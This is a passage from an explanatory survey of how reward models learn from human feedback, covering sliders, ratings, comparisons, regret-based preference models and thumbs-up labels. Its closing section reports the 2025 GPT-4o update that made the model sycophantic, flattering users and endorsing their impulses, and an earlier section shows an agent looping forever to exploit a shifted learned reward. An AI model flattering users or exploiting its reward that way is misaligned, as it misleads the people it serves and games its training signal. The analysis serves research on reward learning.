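A plain choice between two trajectories doesn't show whether one is slightly better or far better. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people placed a slider between two trajectories to show how strongly they preferred one. The slider improved learning significantly over plain choices, both in simulation and in a user study. Users found plain choices slightly easier and, to the researchers' surprise, didn't feel that the slider let them express more.

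The slider gives a score, but that score measures the difference between two things the person can see. The slider's success suggests that numbers help when they have a fixed point of reference, and that a plain choice leaves out useful information.

### Which agents behave better

White and colleagues object to comparisons because they are purely relative. Someone watching two bad clips can say only which is better, not that both are bad. Judged by its trainer's choices, an agent may therefore improve steadily while the trainer has no way to tell it how far it is from the goal.

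One method learns a reward function from a person's ratings of whole clips, using two or more rating classes. The reward model predicts the total reward for each clip, and the software rescales these totals to between 0 and 1. It then divides this range into one band per class, so that each band contains as many clips as the person put in that class. If a lenient person calls 80 clips out of 100 good, the boundary falls below the top 80. Training adjusts the reward model until each clip's total tends to fall in the band that matches the person's rating.

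Setting the boundaries this way makes the method tolerant of a consistently generous trainer, but it loses some of the supposed advantage of ratings over comparisons. The rescaling removes any constant added to the reward at every step, so for clips of equal length, these ratings can't determine that constant any better than comparisons can.

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) criticises White's method for treating the classes as unrelated, which would make mistaking "very good" for "good" as serious an error as mistaking it for "very bad". It adds regression to correct this. The criticism is only partly right, because the shared scale of totals orders the classes even though the penalty itself does not. In one of White's examples, with five equal bands, the penalty for a "very good" clip is 1.7 if its predicted total lies in the middle of the "good" band and 19.5 if it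 lies in the middle of "very bad".

#### Ratings and comparisons from the same people

White's participants taught Cheetah to run, a simulated swimmer to swim or a one-legged robot to do a backflip. At running, agents trained on ratings did about as well as agents trained on comparisons, and at swimming they did as well or better. The backflip had no programmed reward to measure success by, so the researchers watched videos of the best agents and thought the one trained on ratings came closer to a proper backflip.

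Each person had 30 minutes for each method, enough for about 420 ratings or 260 comparisons. Comparing the methods over equal time is useful to designers who pay for people's time, but the ratings could have done better because there were more of them, even if each one was less informative.

Only six or seven people taught each robot. One person's ratings produced a Cheetah agent that ended with a reward below −10, while most others ended above 20. White and colleagues therefore also compared the three best participants for each method, and ratings did better. That selection is hard to justify, because it drops the failures of whichever method fails more often. Ratings also did better when one of the researchers gave the feedback, but each of those results comes from a single run.

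In questionnaires, participants found comparisons more demanding and more discouraging than scores, but they were evenly split on which they liked more. One participant preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

The study used only two classes, although White and colleagues had reason to expect better results from a longer scale. When one of the researchers rated Cheetah using two to eight classes, three to seven worked better than two or eight. When a program gave the ratings, five or six classes beat comparisons on a walking robot, but only two or three did on a four-legged robot. White and colleagues suspected that the cause was the boundaries they had set for the program's ratings. No single number of classes seems best for every task, so a designer would have to find a good one by trial.

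#### Sorting out one person's scores

Yu and colleagues trained a TAMER agent on each worker's answers and ran every agent ten times on the real robot arm. Agents trained on raw scores, with 5 subtracted so that low ones counted as punishment, earned on average 0.9 less reward than agents trained on good and bad labels.

Their own method, STEADY, is designed to infer what each person meant by a score. It keeps two groups of past scores, one for approval and one for disapproval, and puts each new score in whichever group leaves the two farther apart. A 6 can therefore count as approval from a strict person and disapproval from a generous one. STEADY then gives more weight to scores that lie well away from the other group. Agents trained with it earned 4.22 more than with labels and 5.12 more than with raw scores, where the best possible result was 14 and the worst −50.

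The same scores did slightly worse than labels or clearly better, depending on how the software converted them. The task was simple, and the researchers developed STEADY on the same data they used to test it. Still, the result is a reason not to blame people for what may be a poor conversion of their scores.

#### GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE

A larger data set allows a similar test with comparisons. GUIDE, a 2024 system, collected real-time scores from 50 people who watched agents play Bowling and two search games, Find Treasure and Hide and Seek. Each person trained an agent for five minutes in Bowling and ten in each search game, giving continuous scores between −1 and 1. During this training, the agent added the scores to a rare reward for finishing. Afterwards, GUIDE's model of the scores supplied them in the person's place.

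*Pref-GUIDE* leaves the live phase unchanged but changes how that model learns. It takes ten consecutive scores, covering about five seconds, and forms all 45 possible pairs. In each pair the clip with the higher score wins, unless the scores differ by less than 5% of the range, which counts as a tie. If a person gives 0.20, 0.50 and 0.55 in quick succession, the second and third clips tie and both beat the first. A minute later the same person may have become stricter and give similar behaviour −0.3, but *Pref-GUIDE* never compares that score with the earlier ones.

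The case for doing this rests partly on maps that place similar clips close together and colour them by score. In the two search games, neighbouring clips had very different scores, so similar-looking behaviour got inconsistent feedback. This doesn't prove that the trainer's standards rose. Momentary inattention would produce the same mixture, as would clips that look alike but differ in something the trainer cared about. The pattern was less clear in Bowling.

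When people gave good feedback, models trained on comparisons led to better agents than models trained on the scores themselves. Noisy or inattentive trainers were harder to learn from, so a second version trains a separate model for each person and combines the models' votes on which of two clips is better. Agents trained on the votes did well across the full range of trainers, and in the more complex tasks they beat agents trained on a detailed reward written by experts.

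Both methods started from the same scores, so this is good evidence that discarding the exact values can help. It is weaker evidence about asking people to compare, because nobody was asked to make comparisons. The voting version also pools feedback from many people, which would reduce noise with any method.

However, Yu's worst agents came from a condition in which the software counted a score as approval if it was above the average of the last 20 and as disapproval otherwise. They were 6.07 below STEADY. The rule probably did badly because it has to count some good moves in a run of them as bad, whereas a model trained on pairs can rank one good move below another without predicting punishment for it. But like Shah's two halves, pairs taken from five seconds of play rarely compare clumsy early behaviour with skilled later behaviour, so the model has to connect the two through clips that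 resemble each other.

#### Feedback from programs and ratings of written answers

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six types of feedback in ten simulated environments. The types were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, and two kinds of description, in which the program either gives a value to a group of similar situations or picks the better of two groups. They used 10,000 examples of each type.

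When feedback was error-free, every type could train competitive agents, and in three environments some types matched an expert agent. The two kinds of description usually did best, which testing only scores and comparisons would not have shown.

A program generated all the feedback. It made ratings by dividing the range of clip totals into ten equal parts, and it left out comparisons between clips with nearly equal totals. People would face those hard pairs, and would not divide the range so evenly. Metz and colleagues also tested noisy feedback, but they had to choose how noisy to make each type, and they call for studies with people to find realistic values. Those values matter because, in Shah's analysis, which method is better depends on how noisy people are when they score and when they compare.

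For language models, data for a fair test are hard to find because the two kinds of reward model need people to answer in different formats. Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added comparisons to a data set of answers that people had already rated, and used it for what its abstract calls the first head-to-head test on matched data. The researchers then built a reward model combining both kinds of training, which scored 94.1 on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and ranked first among more than 140 models on 1 October 2024. RewardBench checks whether a model ranks the better of two answers higher, so getting the distance between them right would not raise a model's score.

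Researchers are still looking for better ways to use ratings. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) again uses ratings in which people sort whole trajectories into a few ordered classes, with no other reward available.

### What people mean when they prefer a clip

A designer who switches to comparisons still has to decide what "better" means. The method of Christiano and colleagues assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, proposed instead that people judge how good the decisions in the clip were. They call the relevant quantity regret. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a one-move clip is

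V\*(s) − (r + γV\*(s′))

where V\* is the value of a state to an agent that behaves perfectly from then on. Regret is 0 for a best move, and grows with how much the move gives away.

On the six-cell grid, with a reward of 1 for entering Goal and γ = 0.9, V\* is 0.9 at Start and 1 at M.

| Move in the clip | Reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| From Start right to M | 0 | 0 |
| From Start into the left wall | 0 | 0.09 |
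| From M right into Goal | 1 | 0 |
| From M back to Start | 0 | 0.19 |

If people judged clips by the sum of rewards, they would choose at random between walking towards the goal and walking into the wall, which seems unlikely for anyone who knows where the goal is. They would also prefer the clip that enters Goal to the one that moves from Start to M. Those two clips have equal regret, because each agent did the best it could from where it was. When Knox and colleagues asked people to compare short clips of a vehicle on a grid, regret predicted their choices better than the sum of rewards did.

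Regret is the negative of the advantage, measured against optimal behaviour, whereas COACH assumes that trainers measure against the agent's current behaviour. The earlier disagreement about what key presses mean therefore also applies to comparisons, since a preference may reflect either the reward the agent earned in the clip or how well it chose its actions.

#### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

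In a follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), Knox and colleagues asked what happens if people judge by regret but the software assumes they add up rewards. The software then learns a function that is approximately the advantage under perfect behaviour, and gives it to the agent as a reward.

With exact values, the mistake does little damage. On the grid, each best move earns 0 and every other move earns less, so an agent that maximises the sum still takes the short route. But comparisons don't determine what constant is added to every value. If the learned values are all higher by c, entering Goal from M earns c, while moving from M to Start earns c − 0.19 and moving back earns c. At γ = 0.9, repeating that loop forever from M is worth 10c − 1, which is more than entering Goal whenever c is above about 0.11. With c = 0.5, for example, the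 loop is worth 4 and entering Goal is worth 0.5.

This is the positive circuit again, even though nobody has praised the agent too much. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards to have a mean of 0 in their tasks without endings. Doing the same here would make c positive, because advantages under perfect behaviour are never above 0.

Making the agent myopic, as in TAMER, solves this problem because c no longer affects its choices. Knox and colleagues recommend this if the learned function is really an advantage, and it also saves the computing time that reinforcement learning would take. But a myopic agent can't work out a detour, as in the blocked maze.

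A reward model that scores a language model's whole answer, as InstructGPT's does, largely avoids the difficulty. The answer counts as a single action with nothing after it, so its advantage and reward differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Good and bad labels on single items have remained in use because they are cheap to collect. A company can gather them from ordinary use of its product, whereas few people would want to read two answers to every question. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains language models directly on such labels. The algorithm makes an answer labelled desirable more probable than it was under the original model, and an undesirable one less probable. It measures both changes against a reference point, which is how far the model has already moved on average. It adjusts the model less for answers already far above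 or below that point, so one mistaken label on such an answer has little effect.

For models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or outperformed a leading method that learns from comparisons. However, the researchers obtained most of their labels by splitting comparisons, counting the preferred answer as desirable and the other as undesirable. Labels from people who see only one answer could be less consistent, for the reasons Yu's study illustrates.

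*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) also uses a good or bad label on each trajectory, and tries to group users who want different things. In its tests of imperfect feedback, a program scores each trajectory and labels it good if the score passes a threshold. The program then imitates human failings, for example by flipping some labels at random, omitting others, or giving more weight to the end of the trajectory. None of these imitates a person whose threshold changes during the session.

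Labels from the public can also favour agreeable answers, and correcting for noise would not remove that bias. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI noted this bias in user feedback and explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

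OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery they caused. Comparisons might not have prevented it either, because a person shown two answers may also prefer the flattering one. Users may have rated consistently, but a thumbs-up meant that they liked an answer, and the training treated it as a sign that the answer was good.
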